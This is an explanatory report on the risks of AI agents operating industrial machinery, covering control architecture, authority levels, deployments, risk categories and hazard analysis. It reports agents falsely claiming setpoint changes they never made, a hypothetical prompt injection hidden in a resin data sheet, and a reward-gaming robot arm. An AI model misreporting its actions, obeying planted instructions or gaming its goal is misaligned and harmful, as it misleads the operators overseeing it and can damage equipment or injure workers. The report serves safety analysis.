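# Risks of AI Agents That Can Operate Industrial Machinery

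## How an AI agent comes to move a machine

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose actions toward a goal and carries them out through tools, which are functions that other software provides. In an office, the tools might search a database or send an email. In a factory, they can connect to operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment and processes. An agent with that connection can change a temperature, stop a conveyor or move a robot, and its mistakes can damage equipment, spoil product or injure people.

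An AI agent in a factory does nearly everything through the kinds of automation equipment that factories used long before AI agents existed. The harm a bad command can do depends on that equipment and on which parts of it the agent can write to. Most industrial agents built on large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind chatbots) still advise people or coordinate work. A few plants let AI control a process directly, but the best-documented of these use a kind of AI other than LLMs.

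### The equipment between the agent and the motor

A hypothetical plant makes composite panels. A robot in a fenced loading cell places uncured panels on a conveyor, which carries them through an 18-metre oven at 180 °C, where the resin hardens. At the normal belt speed of 0.3 metres a minute, each panel spends an hour in the oven. An AI agent built on an LLM supervises the oven. It has write access to the oven temperature and conveyor speed, meaning it has permission to change them. It can read the robot cell's status but cannot command the robot.

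Temperature sensors in the oven feed a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that reads sensors and drives motors, valves and heaters in a fixed, repeating cycle. *PLCBench* (2026), a benchmark of what LLM agents can do to a process once they have access to its PLC, describes how, in each cycle, the PLC reads the sensor values, evaluates its control logic using stored values and the operators' settings, and sends new commands to the actuators. The process responds, and the PLC reads the result in the next cycle. The operators' settings include the setpoint, the target value for the PLC to maintain. If the setpoint is 180 °C and the sensors read 176 °C, the control logic raises the heater power without needing AI.

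Operators watch and command many controllers at once through supervisory software called SCADA. Refineries and chemical plants often use a distributed control system (DCS) instead, which combines the controllers and the operators' screens in one product. These systems are the natural place to connect an agent, because software with the right permissions can change a setpoint just as an operator can.

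Some of the protection against bad commands comes from interlocks, which are fixed logic that blocks an action or stops a machine when a stated condition is not met. At the invented plant, the heaters cannot run unless the circulation fan is turning, and the conveyor stops if someone opens the gate of the robot cell. The oven also has a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and actuators used only to bring the process to a safe state. It cuts the heater power at 210 °C and shares nothing with the PLC, so that one fault cannot disable both the control and the protection.

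Engineers commonly sort this equipment by the Purdue model, a scale that runs from the physical process up to the company's office network. The level descriptions below follow guidance on AI in OT that the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, wrote with seven partner bodies.

| Purdue level | What sits there | At the curing-oven plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices: sensors and actuators | Temperature sensors, heaters, belt motor |
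| 1 | Local controllers, such as PLCs | Oven PLC, robot controller |
| 2 | Supervision of one line or process: SCADA, DCS, operator screens | The oven's SCADA screen |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site: production management software, databases of past process values | Production schedule, cure records |
| 4–5 | Enterprise and business networks | Orders, purchasing, email |

According to the guidance, companies typically use predictive machine learning at levels 0 to 3 and LLMs at levels 4 and 5, where the models may work on data exported from the plant. The oven agent departs from that pattern because its language model sends commands that control the heaters, though the model itself might run on a server at level 3 or outside the plant. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plant owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop because of concerns about safety and delay.

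### One command, step by step

An LLM agent works in turns. *PLCBench* describes each turn as follows. The model selects one action, a surrounding program called the runner validates and executes it, and the model uses the result to choose its next action. Suppose the oven agent fetches the cure records in one turn and finds that recent panels came out slightly soft. It might read the oven temperatures in the second turn, then in the third call the tool that writes the temperature setpoint, with the value 183 °C.

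An AI model outputs text, which other software must convert into commands a machine accepts. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) describes a prototype that does this with two standards. Each factory module offers its functions over OPC UA, a common protocol for industrial equipment. A small server wraps those functions as tools under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. The model receives only each tool's name, description and input format. The server alone holds the network address and the details of the call, and it sends the command to the module as an ordinary industrial message.

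In a careful design, conventional software called a command check tests the agent's command against fixed limits before passing it to the controller. The check at the oven accepts temperatures from 170 to 185 °C and belt speeds from 0.25 to 0.4 metres a minute, which keep each panel in the heat for 45 to 72 minutes. The new setpoint of 183 °C is within the limits, so the supervisory software sends it to the PLC, which raises the heater power. The agent then reads the temperatures again to see what happened.

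In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) ran this whole chain on real equipment at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. Their plant dries air for a test chamber using commercial machines under a PLC, and several research groups use it daily. Every command from the agent went through a single program, which checked whether the run allowed that setpoint, whether the value was in the permitted range, and whether a person had recently written a value to the plant. The program then applied limits on the size of each step, the total change per hour and per run, and the waiting time between changes. If a command passed, the program wrote the value, read it back and logged it. The program also logged the commands it refused.

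In one task the agent had to raise the dew point (a measure of moisture) of the air leaving the chamber from below −24 °C to between −24 and −21 °C. One night it raised the humidity setpoint by one point, to 6%, then lowered it to 5.5% as the dew point neared the top of the band. The agent changed only the setpoint, and the plant's own controls ran the equipment to meet it. In all eight runs of this task, the dew point reached the band within 21 minutes of the first accepted command.

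Counting a second task, in which the agent had to warm the chamber, 12 of 14 runs reached their target. The checking software refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Some refusals were to be expected, since the agent had no other way to learn which setpoint it was allowed to change or what the limits were; the researchers had deliberately not told it. The agents' false reports are harder to excuse. In at least four runs, they described setpoint changes they had never made.

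The experiment also shows why an LLM agent sits above the PLC rather than replacing it. The runner prompted the agent every ten minutes, which is often enough to control a chamber whose temperature takes hours to settle, but far too infrequent to regulate a heater from moment to moment.

### Five degrees of authority

An AI agent connected to a plant may only be able to read a temperature log, or it may be able to rewrite the controller's program. We can divide this range into five levels of access.

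| Degree of authority | What the agent can do | At the curing oven |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read data | See measurements and records | Reads temperatures and flags a slow drift |
| 2. Recommend | Propose an action that a person carries out | Suggests 183 °C to the operator |
| 3. Write setpoints within limits | Change target values inside a fixed range | Sets 183 °C itself, through the command check |
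| 4. Issue direct commands | Start, stop or move equipment | Stops the belt, or starts the robot's loading routine |
| 5. Change control logic | Alter the program that the PLC runs | Rewrites how the PLC heats the oven |

At the second degree, a person still decides whether to act on what the agent recommends. *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026), written by two engineers at a company that builds industrial control systems, gives a typical case. An agent notices that a machine's failures follow the number of operating cycles rather than the calendar, and recommends changing the maintenance schedule to match. An operator looks at the evidence and decides whether to make the change.

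The third degree removes that person from each decision but keeps the PLC's logic in place, so the equipment still approaches the new target the way its engineers designed. At the fourth degree, direct command, the agent chooses the movement itself, though interlocks still apply. The prototype in *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* operates at this degree because its agents call the functions of factory modules directly. *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents* (Xia, Jazdi and colleagues, University of Stuttgart, 2026) describes another example, a framework in which LLM agents interpret events on the line, draw up production plans and control the operations.

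Many interlocks are lines in the program of the machine's programmable logic controller (PLC), so an agent that can replace the program can remove them, by accident or otherwise. Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, built an assistant at the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA that writes PLC code for a demonstration machine, which sorts coloured metal discs with pneumatic cylinders. Their system separates giving advice, generating code, compiling it and deploying it to the PLC, and an engineer has to trigger the compilation and confirm the deployment. In their example, the engineer asks for a new sequence of discs, compiles the code, loads it and starts the machine. The model could not write suitable code from the list of signals and labels alone, so the researchers also had to explain where the disc magazines stood and which way the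 belt ran. They note that a program can compile without doing the right thing, and that checking what it does takes tests on hardware or review by an expert.

The degree depends on the agent's tools, not on the model it runs on, and one agent can have different degrees for different machines. The oven agent has the third degree for two values and only the first for the robot cell. In etn.se's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn*, Joakim Eriksson of the Swedish research institute RISE says an agent is exactly as good as what its tools let it see and as dangerous as what they let it do. Eriksson built a simulated timber-drying kiln in which agents could request actions within preset limits. None of the models tested recognised that a humidity sensor had begun to drift. The limits did not prevent damage to the simulated timber, because the agents misread the state of the kiln.

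Someone has to choose the degree, but Krans and Idzikowski write that companies have yet to decide who is responsible for that boundary.

### Controllers that learn in a simulator

The longest-running examples of AI in direct control of a plant use reinforcement learning, not language models. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical score for the results and adjusts itself to score higher. The result is a controller for one task. It takes in measurements and outputs control values, but it cannot read a maintenance log or answer a question.

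An LLM agent is close to the opposite of a reinforcement learning controller. Its model learned from a vast body of text, and its information about the particular plant comes mainly from its prompt and tools. It can take on a new task from a sentence of instruction, but it is less predictable. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that engineers usually build randomness into an LLM's output, so the same input may not produce the same response. Engineers can run a reinforcement learning controller through simulated disturbances with the same inputs it will have in service, but an LLM agent's inputs may include any text that reaches it, which leaves far more to test. Vendors call both kinds "AI agents", so people can easily mistake a success with one for evidence about the other.

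The most prominent deployment is at the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025), the Japanese automation company that supplied the system, announced that several coordinated agents directly control the plant's acid gas removal unit. The unit uses a chemical called an amine to remove hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas, then heats the amine with steam so it can be reused. The agents use a reinforcement learning algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

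Yokogawa first built a simulator of the plant, then trained the agents and evaluated their reliability in it. It then introduced them in three phases, section by section, until they controlled the core process. The agents work through the plant's existing control system. Engineer Live's *AI agency*, a trade article that follows the companies' account, says that the safety and interlock functions stayed fully intact and that the agents can adapt to scenarios outside their training. However, Yokogawa's own definition of autonomous control AI covers unfamiliar situations only "to a certain extent".

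Yokogawa reports that the unit uses 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, and that operators intervene much less often. The company called these results initial and said a detailed evaluation was still under way. The announcement gives no baseline or measuring period, so the savings are best read as a supplier's early estimate. The claim that the agents control the unit is better supported, because Aramco put its name to the announcement.

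The same algorithm has a longer record at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Yokogawa (2022) reported that it ran a distillation column there for 35 days. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, formally adopted it after a field test of almost a year. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, gives the fullest account. Operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the level in the column steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not fully solved this problem. Engineers trained the controller on a simulator and checked its behaviour. For six months it only recommended settings, and operators typed in the ones they accepted. After that it controlled the valves itself, inside rule-based limits, with the plant's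 alarms and interlocks active and an operator able to switch it off.

ENEOS Materials says the system has now run for more than four years without problems related to the model, and steam use fell by about 40% compared with manual control. These figures come from the user and the supplier, but four years of routine production is still stronger evidence than a laboratory run. The case also shows a plant deliberately moving from the second degree of authority to at least the third. It covers two valves on one column, and Yoshiro Sakura, the ENEOS manager who presented it, said the AI "was never the only safety barrier".

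### What vendors have announced, and what plants do

The manufacturing agents announced in 2026 are mostly LLM-style systems that plan, investigate and call tools, and their makers promise them more authority than they have documented in use. In April Sight Machine (2026), a US company that sells software for analysing factory data, previewed "crews" of agents at the Hannover Messe trade fair. The agents start by analysing and recommending, and manufacturers can later let them control specific settings. In its announcement, the company named no factory that has done so. In October Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise said they would develop agents to "recommend or initiate" corrective actions, while people keep the critical decisions. Chemical Processing reported that the plan builds on a system that has operated for three years at CMPC, a Chilean pulp and paper producer.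 That system monitors the health of control equipment, which is the first degree.

Rockwell Automation, a large US maker of PLCs, has shown a product that involves the fifth. According to iProUP's *Cómo la IA empieza a programar máquinas en fábricas*, agents in its FactoryTalk Conductor platform will propose changes to controller programs and test them in simulation, and engineers will review each change before it goes into production. Rockwell expects to sell it from the first quarter of 2027. NVIDIA (2026) published a blueprint in which agents investigate production problems, such as a failed circuit board. Siemens presented an agent that adapts the design of a robot gripper, simulates it and prepares the data for 3D printing. The production cell meant to extend this approach to the factory floor is still in development, according to Automation World's *Siemens Integrates Agentic AI Into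 Additive Manufacturing To Enable Adaptive Production*.

None of these announcements describes an LLM agent routinely writing to production machinery. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) also found little operational use in its review of 88 publications, each describing a concrete industrial agent built on an LLM or a similar general-purpose model. It placed 75% of them at the stage of laboratory validation or demonstration and only eight (9.1%) at or near operational use. Helping users was the most common purpose, making up 31% of all purposes recorded, while control made up 10%. The reviewers searched for publications in September 2025, so the review leaves out the past year's systems, and published research is an imperfect guide to what companies run privately.

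Practitioners gave similar accounts in 2026. Krans and Idzikowski write that most industrial deployments still monitor conditions and notify people, and they consider agents that update control logic in real time a longer-term prospect. TechTarget, a technology trade publisher, likewise reports that agents do more coordination than control. They route work, check stock and suggest which technician to send. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies. The companies used agents in production only at the first three levels of a six-level maturity scale, although four were experimenting with higher levels. The interviews concern software engineering, where a mistake is usually easier to undo than on a production line.

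Surveys of AI adoption can give a very different impression. Rockwell's own survey of 1,560 manufacturing leaders in 17 countries, which iProUP also reports, found that 34% of operations already include AI. That figure covers AI of every kind, so it could include both a camera that spots scratched parts and an agent that controls the oven temperature.

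## The six categories of risk and how they relate

The risks of letting an AI agent operate industrial machinery fall roughly into six categories: unsafe actions, cascading failures, cybersecurity, over-reliance, governance gaps and certification. The categories overlap because they describe different kinds of things. An unsafe action is an event, while a cascading failure is a way for harm to spread. Cyberattacks and over-reliance either cause harm or weaken the defences against it. Gaps in governance and certification leave a plant's operators without good reason to trust the agent. These categories are used here for convenience and are not an established standard, and government agencies divide the same risks differently.

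### What each category covers

An unsafe action is a command from the agent that leads to a hazard, or the agent's failure to give a command that would have prevented one. It happens at a particular moment, such as when the curing-oven agent slows the belt too far. CISA and ASD's ACSC quote a definition of safety from the US standards institute NIST that covers damage to equipment, property and the environment as well as injury. By that definition, a command that wrecks a robot is unsafe even if nobody is nearby, but a setpoint that only wastes electricity is not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, considers unreliable agents riskier than other unreliable AI because they act autonomously, which makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm.

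In a cascading failure, one error changes the data, material or physical conditions that another machine, agent or person depends on, and the problem spreads. If the oven belt slows and the robot keeps loading at its usual pace, panels pile up at the entrance even though the robot is following its program. A worn bearing can start a cascade without any error by an agent, and an agent that misreads the result can make it worse.

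Cybersecurity concerns deliberate interference. An attacker may take over the plant's own agent, for example by prompt injection, which is placing text in material an AI model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Attackers can also use their own agents against a plant that has none. CISA has responded to numerous incidents involving such agents, some at US critical infrastructure organisations, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. An attack can cause an unsafe action directly, or it can remove a defence, for instance by widening the limits in the command check.

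Over-reliance weakens the human defence because the people supervising the agent stop checking its output properly or lose the skill to run the machine without it. The failure to check is called automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as "the tendency to trust AI system outputs without sufficient scrutiny". It can last for months without consequence, because it does harm only when the agent is wrong.

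A governance gap exists when an organisation has not settled who may give the agent write access, who reviews changes to the agent, what it must log or who is responsible for the results. A certification gap exists when nobody has shown, to the standard the job requires, that the agent is fit for a safety-related task. Both are failures of assurance, the evidence and procedures that give people good reason to trust a system. Neither gap directly changes what a machine does, so an agent that controls an oven might run without trouble for years with no certificate and no named owner.

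Managers can close many governance gaps by making and enforcing a decision. Certification is harder because it needs technical evidence that may not exist. *Agent Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on factory agents built on general-purpose AI models, points out that the functional safety standards IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 assume that engineers can analyse control logic exhaustively, which they cannot do for an LLM.

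In the simplest sequence, an attack or a model's mistake leads to an unsafe action, whose effects then spread through connected machines. Over-reliance makes operators less likely to stop the action, and better governance or certification might have exposed the weakness beforehand. Bad data cascading from another system can also cause the agent to act unsafely in the first place.

### Two official lists

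*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, ASD's ACSC and partners, December 2025) lists ten AI risks for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. They are cybersecurity, data quality, model drift, lack of explainability, operator cognitive load and unnecessary downtime, regulatory compliance, AI dependency, interoperability, complexity, and reliability. The agencies say the list is not exhaustive. The list covers machine learning in general as well as LLMs and agents, so several of the risks apply even to a model that only predicts when a bearing will wear out.

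In the table from CISA and ASD's ACSC, unsafe actions and cascades don't have their own rows. They appear mainly in a second column, which lists each risk's effects on OT. For example, cascading compromise is listed as an effect of cybersecurity risks, and cascading failure as an effect of unreliable AI. This separates causes from consequences more cleanly than the six categories do. Eight of the ten rows include some loss of safety among the effects; the exceptions are interoperability and AI dependency. The omission for AI dependency is odd, since that row includes the risk that operators may miss critical safety information.

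The second list deals specifically with agents. Six agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK wrote ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which has five categories of risk:

- Privilege: the agent has more access than its task needs, or an attacker uses its identity.
- Design and configuration: the system is insecure as built, for example because it checks permissions only at start-up.
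- Behaviour: the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, misleads people, shows unforeseen abilities or follows an attacker's instructions.
- Structure: connections between agents, tools and outside components let errors and attacks spread.
- Accountability: people cannot establish what the agent did or why. The agencies also put inaccurate output here.

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* covers agentic AI in "IT environments", according to NCSC-NZ's page for the document (2026), which dates it to 1 May 2026. Its intended readers include operators of critical infrastructure, but its five risk scenarios involve office and computing tasks, such as approving purchases, handling customer support and installing software patches, and in none of them does an agent operate machinery. For governance in operational technology (OT), it refers readers to the December guidance.

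The following table gives the nearest equivalents in each list. The matches are approximate, and some risks appear more than once.

| Category | December 2025: AI in OT | May 2026: agentic AI in IT |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | Reliability; also an effect of most other risks | Behaviour; inaccurate output, under accountability |
| Cascading failures | No row; an effect of cybersecurity and reliability risks | Structure |
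| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | Privilege; design and configuration; parts of behaviour and structure |
| Over-reliance | AI dependency; partly operator cognitive load | No category; limited visibility, under accountability, is closest |
| Governance gaps | Regulatory compliance; lack of explainability | Accountability; partly privilege |
| Certification | Partly regulatory compliance and reliability | No category |
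| Poor fit with the six | Data quality; model drift; interoperability; complexity; unnecessary downtime | Exposure of sensitive data, under structure |

The scope of the May document may explain why it has no category for certification, since most office software needs no functional safety approval. Scope does not explain why over-reliance is missing too, since it can affect someone approving payments as easily as someone watching an oven.

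The May categories overlap too. Outside components appear under design and structure, and hallucinations (plausible but false output) under structure and accountability. ASD's ACSC and its co-authors acknowledge that the risks can interact unpredictably, and they recommend methods that analyse the whole system instead of each component separately.

Researchers categorize these risks in other ways. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) groups cascading failures with unsafe tool use as safety failures. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from what agents still do badly in industry: understanding plant data, making reliable decisions, working together, completing long tasks and adapting to change. It treats errors that spread to later stages of production as part of the difficulty with long tasks. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework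 for governing agents, traces cascading errors to the design of systems with several agents. All of these classifications are reasonable, but the choice affects who has to deal with cascades. A plant that treats them as a system design problem will probably assign them to its engineers, while one that treats them as a cybersecurity problem may assign them to a team that doesn't work with the machinery.

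### What fits poorly

The six categories include one for deliberate attacks but none for the ordinary technical faults that lead an agent to act wrongly, such as poor data quality. In the simulated timber kiln at RISE, a humidity sensor misled the agents because it had begun to drift, not because an attacker had tampered with it.

Model drift occurs when the model no longer suits the process, even though the sensors may be accurate. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe it as a loss of accuracy over time when a model receives data that its training did not represent, and they note that changes to production can affect performance. If the oven plant switched to a resin that cures faster, a model trained on the old cure records might keep recommending an hour in the oven.

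Interoperability problems arise when new AI systems and existing equipment use different protocols or data formats. Suppose the plant replaces its belt drive with one that takes its speed in feet per minute. The agent still sends the usual 0.3, meaning metres per minute, and the command check accepts it because 0.3 is within the permitted range. The belt then moves at about 0.09 metres per minute, and each panel spends more than three hours in the oven instead of one. CISA and ASD's ACSC list only higher maintenance costs and recovery problems as effects of poor interoperability, but here the mismatch could ruin a batch or cause a jam.

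An investigator could correctly label each of these faults as the cause of an unsafe action, but the label would not be very useful because the remedies differ. The fix might be to replace a sensor, update a model or correct a unit. Complexity is even harder to classify because it can make every other fault more likely and harder to find, yet it is not an event with a specific date.

Some losses involve no hazard. If an agent raises a false alarm and the line stops safely, the plant loses production but nobody is in danger. The December table includes unnecessary downtime as a risk, but the six categories focus on safety and would tend to omit it.

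They also cover little harm to workers beyond injury and lost skills. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study of AI agents at work, includes stress, the displacement of professional judgement and shifts in bargaining power. It finds that automation concentrates risk in the organisation, as legal exposure or operational failure, while agents that assist people concentrate it in the individual worker. A plant that limits its agent to recommendations may therefore reduce the danger from the oven while making the operator's job worse.

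Worker privacy has no clear place either. An agent that reads machine records and operator log-ins could reveal how fast each person works and how long their breaks last. CISA and ASD's ACSC tell plant owners to protect personal information in OT data, and they mention privacy under regulatory compliance, but their guidance leaves out fairness, bias and ethics. Calling intrusive monitoring a governance gap does not solve the problem, because a company could formally approve the monitoring, log every use and still treat its workers badly.

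### One oven incident, several categories

Suppose that in March the plant's engineers lower the minimum belt speed that the command check allows from 0.25 to 0.1 metres a minute for a trial, and nobody changes it back. In June a data sheet for a new resin arrives with a hidden instruction for any AI system that reads it to run the belt as slowly as possible. The agent reads the sheet and sets the speed to 0.1, which would keep each panel in the oven for three hours. It tells the operator that the new resin needs longer to cure. The operator has not questioned the agent for weeks and does not open the data sheet. The robot goes on loading at its normal pace, which is three times too fast for the slowed belt. Panels overlap at the oven entrance, jam and bend the robot's gripper.

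The speed command was an unsafe action, and the hidden sentence was a cyberattack. The operator's acceptance was over-reliance, the forgotten limit was a governance gap, and the jam was a cascade. There was a certification gap in this respect only if the plant's safety assessment counted the command check as protection against jams and nobody had shown that the software was fit for that purpose. The safety instrumented system did not trip because the oven never came near its 210 °C limit.

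This accident has five labels, possibly six, so if the plant adds up labels, it will count one bent gripper at least five times. If it allows only one label per incident, the label will depend on who fills in the form. A security analyst might choose the attack, while a production manager might choose the operator's mistake. Unsafe actions would rank high in almost any count because most accidents that an agent causes include one. No count of accidents would show how common over-reliance is, since an operator can go months without checking the agent before anything jams.

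Existing records of AI incidents have similar problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that some classification schemes sort incidents by cause and others by harm, so reasonable people may classify the same event differently. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, hosts several schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026) tested a ranking of security risks from the software security group OWASP against 6,639 incidents. Three language models independently assigned each incident to one of 20 entries or marked it as out of scope, and they disagreed over some pairs of entries. An event like the oven jam would lose most of its labels under this method because each incident can have only one entry.

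Databases define incidents differently. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the AI Incident Database with a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. If the operator had noticed the slow belt in time, the event could count as an incident in the AI Incident Database, which includes near misses, but only as a hazard in the OECD monitor. Both rely on news reports, so a jam inside a private factory might never appear in either. They probably share many sources, so adding their totals would count some events twice. The paper also argues that under-reporting is so widespread that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm.

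The *Aviation Occurrence Categories*, a common set of labels for aviation accidents and incidents, handles overlap by allowing several categories for one occurrence. CICTT, the international team that maintains the categories, writes rules for cases where two labels would describe the same thing. For example, if an unmanned aircraft loses its data link as a direct result of a component failure, investigators record only the component failure. A plant that followed this practice would count the oven jam once and attach all five categories to it. After enough incidents, its engineers could see how often a forgotten limit and an unquestioning operator appear in the same incident.

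## Unsafe actions: how an agent gives a machine the wrong command

Whether a command is safe depends on what the machine is doing when the command arrives. Setting a curing oven to 185 °C may be right at ten o'clock but ruin a batch at eleven. Safety engineers therefore look for dangerous combinations of a command and its circumstances. One established method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

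STPA treats accidents as control failures, which can happen even when no part has broken. This makes it well suited to AI agents, because panels may burn even when the model outputs a valid command, the PLC executes it and the heaters work perfectly.

The analysis has four steps. Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. At the oven, the losses might be an injury, a fire or a panel that breaks in use, and the hazards include overheated panels, panels that leave the oven soft, and a pile-up at the entrance. The engineers then draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and what information comes back. For each command, they ask when it would lead to a hazard. Finally, they work out how that could happen.

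### Four types of unsafe control action

STPA's term for an unsafe action by a controller is an unsafe control action. There are four types.

| Type | Example at the curing oven |
|---|---|
| The agent does not give a needed command | Some heaters fail and the oven sinks to 170 °C. The agent leaves the belt at normal speed instead of slowing it, and the panels come out soft. |
| The agent gives a harmful command | The agent raises the temperature to 185 °C while thick panels are in the oven, and their cores overheat. |
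| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | The robot switches from panels that need 70 minutes to panels that need 50. The agent speeds up the belt at once, while the last of the slower-curing panels are still inside. |
| The command lasts too long or ends too soon | The agent raises the temperature for a batch from a cold store. It leaves the setting in place after the last cold panel has gone, and the panels that follow become brittle. |

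A setpoint stays in force until someone changes it, so its duration matters. Omitted commands are hard to find afterwards because a log of the agent's commands has no entry for them. An engineer who reviews only that log will miss them.

Engineers turn each unsafe control action into a rule. In the third example, the rule might be that the agent must not speed up the belt while a panel that needs 70 minutes is in the oven. To follow it, the agent needs data on which panels are inside and when the last slow one will leave. If the plant records only the number of panels loaded, the agent cannot follow the rule reliably, however good its model is.

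### Why a permitted value can still be unsafe

The command check at the oven accepts temperatures from 170 to 185 °C and belt speeds from 0.25 to 0.4 metres a minute. It checks temperature and speed separately, so it passes some unsuitable combinations. A panel needs the equivalent of 60 minutes at 180 °C. As a rough rule, a chemical reaction doubles in speed for every 10 °C rise. If the resin follows this rule, a panel at 170 °C and the highest permitted belt speed spends 45 minutes in the oven but gets the equivalent of only 22.5 minutes at 180 °C. At 185 °C and the lowest belt speed, it spends 72 minutes in the oven and gets the equivalent of about 102. Exact figures would require a measured curve for the resin.

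The plant could fix this by checking temperature and belt speed together. A danger that depends on something outside the command is harder to deal with. Many resins give off heat as they harden, and a thick panel loses that heat slowly, so its core can become hotter than the surrounding air. A setting of 185 °C might therefore suit a thin panel but damage a thick one. To distinguish the two cases, the software would also need data on panel thickness.

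Stopping a machine can also be unsafe. If an agent with direct command of the belt stopped it because of a noisy bearing, the panels inside would stay in the heat. In its report on the simulated timber kiln at RISE, etn.se similarly distinguishes between detecting that a machine is about to fail and slowing or stopping it, which can affect other parts of production.

### A false picture of the process

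In STPA, every controller acts on a process model, its internal picture of the equipment and how the equipment responds. An LLM agent gets this picture from its prompt and tool results, and if the picture is wrong, the agent can reason correctly and still give an unsafe command.

In the RISE experiment, no model noticed that the kiln's humidity sensor was drifting. No alarm sounded even though the simulated timber was damaged, according to etn.se. The article doesn't name the models, give the number of runs, report how the agents handled other faults, or compare them with a human operator or conventional fault-detection software. The result shows that this failure can happen to several models, but it is weak evidence of how often agents would miss a bad sensor in a working kiln.

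Gradual sensor drift is hard to spot partly because the control system keeps the reading steady. Suppose the oven's temperature sensor reads too low by another half a degree each day. The PLC adds heat to keep the reading at 180 °C. After 20 days the oven is at 190 °C, but the operator's screen has shown 180 °C the whole time. The safety instrumented system does not trip, because its limit is 210 °C. An agent that reads only this sensor cannot tell that anything is wrong.

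Other measurements can help the agent detect the drift. An oven loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between its temperature and the room's. In a factory at 20 °C, the drift raises that difference from 160 to 170 degrees, so the heaters use about 6% more power. They would use the same extra power if the sensor were accurate and the factory had cooled to 10 °C, because the difference would also be 170 degrees. The agent needs both the heater power and the room temperature to tell these situations apart, and it must also account for how many panels are in the oven.

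Some agents are designed to act on very little information. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an agent that responds to intrusions in OT networks. It learned from 14 days of network traffic and uses six packet counts (tallies of messages on the network) to decide whether to reboot a live process. These counts may reveal an intruder, but they do not directly show whether a vessel is full or a robot is holding a load, which determines whether a reboot is dangerous. Two weeks of traffic could also leave out a monthly cleaning or a seasonal product, so the agent might mistake normal activity for an attack.

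### Invented facts and missing context

An agent with accurate sensors can still introduce false information itself. In Joo and Kim's tests on the Korean air-drying plant, for example, the agent falsely reported setpoint changes. Such reports can mislead the agent as well as the person reading them, because an LLM agent usually receives its earlier messages again on each turn and may base its next action on one it never took.

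Suppose some of the oven's heaters fail, and the agent writes that it has slowed the belt to 0.25 metres a minute but never calls the tool that changes the speed. On the next turn, its own message indicates that the problem is solved. The belt is still moving at 0.3 metres a minute, and the agent has committed an unsafe control action of the missing-command type. It could find the mistake by reading the belt speed from the PLC instead of relying on its earlier message.

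An agent can also give a wrong command when it has a correct number but lacks the context to interpret it. etn.se gives the example of a 50-degree reading, which can be normal in a timber kiln but may indicate a serious fault in a cooling system. RISE is working on ways to label industrial data with what the sensor measures, where it sits, what unit it uses and which values are reasonable for the process.

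An agent can give the wrong command because it does not know where a sensor is. Suppose a sensor in an oven's exhaust duct normally reads 165 °C, but its label says only "oven temperature 2". An agent might conclude that part of the oven is too cold and raise the setpoint, even though the number, the unit and the command are all valid. Even a year of readings from the duct would not correct the mistake, because they would all carry the same misleading label.

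Labels alone would not have revealed the drift in the humidity sensor. A slowly drifting value can stay within its reasonable range for a long time, and a perfect description of the sensor does not show that its readings are accurate. The work on context is part of OTTO, a project that RISE coordinates. According to *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability*, the project record from the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova, OTTO began in April 2026 and runs until April 2029, so RISE is still at an early stage of developing these methods.

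Context is just as important when an agent writes PLC code, as Kersting and Benndorf found with their disc-sorting machine. A model cannot determine from the signal name "belt forward" whether forward means towards the magazine or away from it, and code that assumes either direction can compile.

### Goals that leave something out

An agent may have an accurate picture of the process but pursue the wrong target. This is called goal misspecification, and it happens when the agent's instruction or score leaves out something its designers want. In a 2017 experiment, researchers at the AI company DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to stack a red toy brick on a blue one. Part of the score depended on the height of the red brick's underside. The algorithm learned to turn the brick upside down, which raised the underside without stacking anything.

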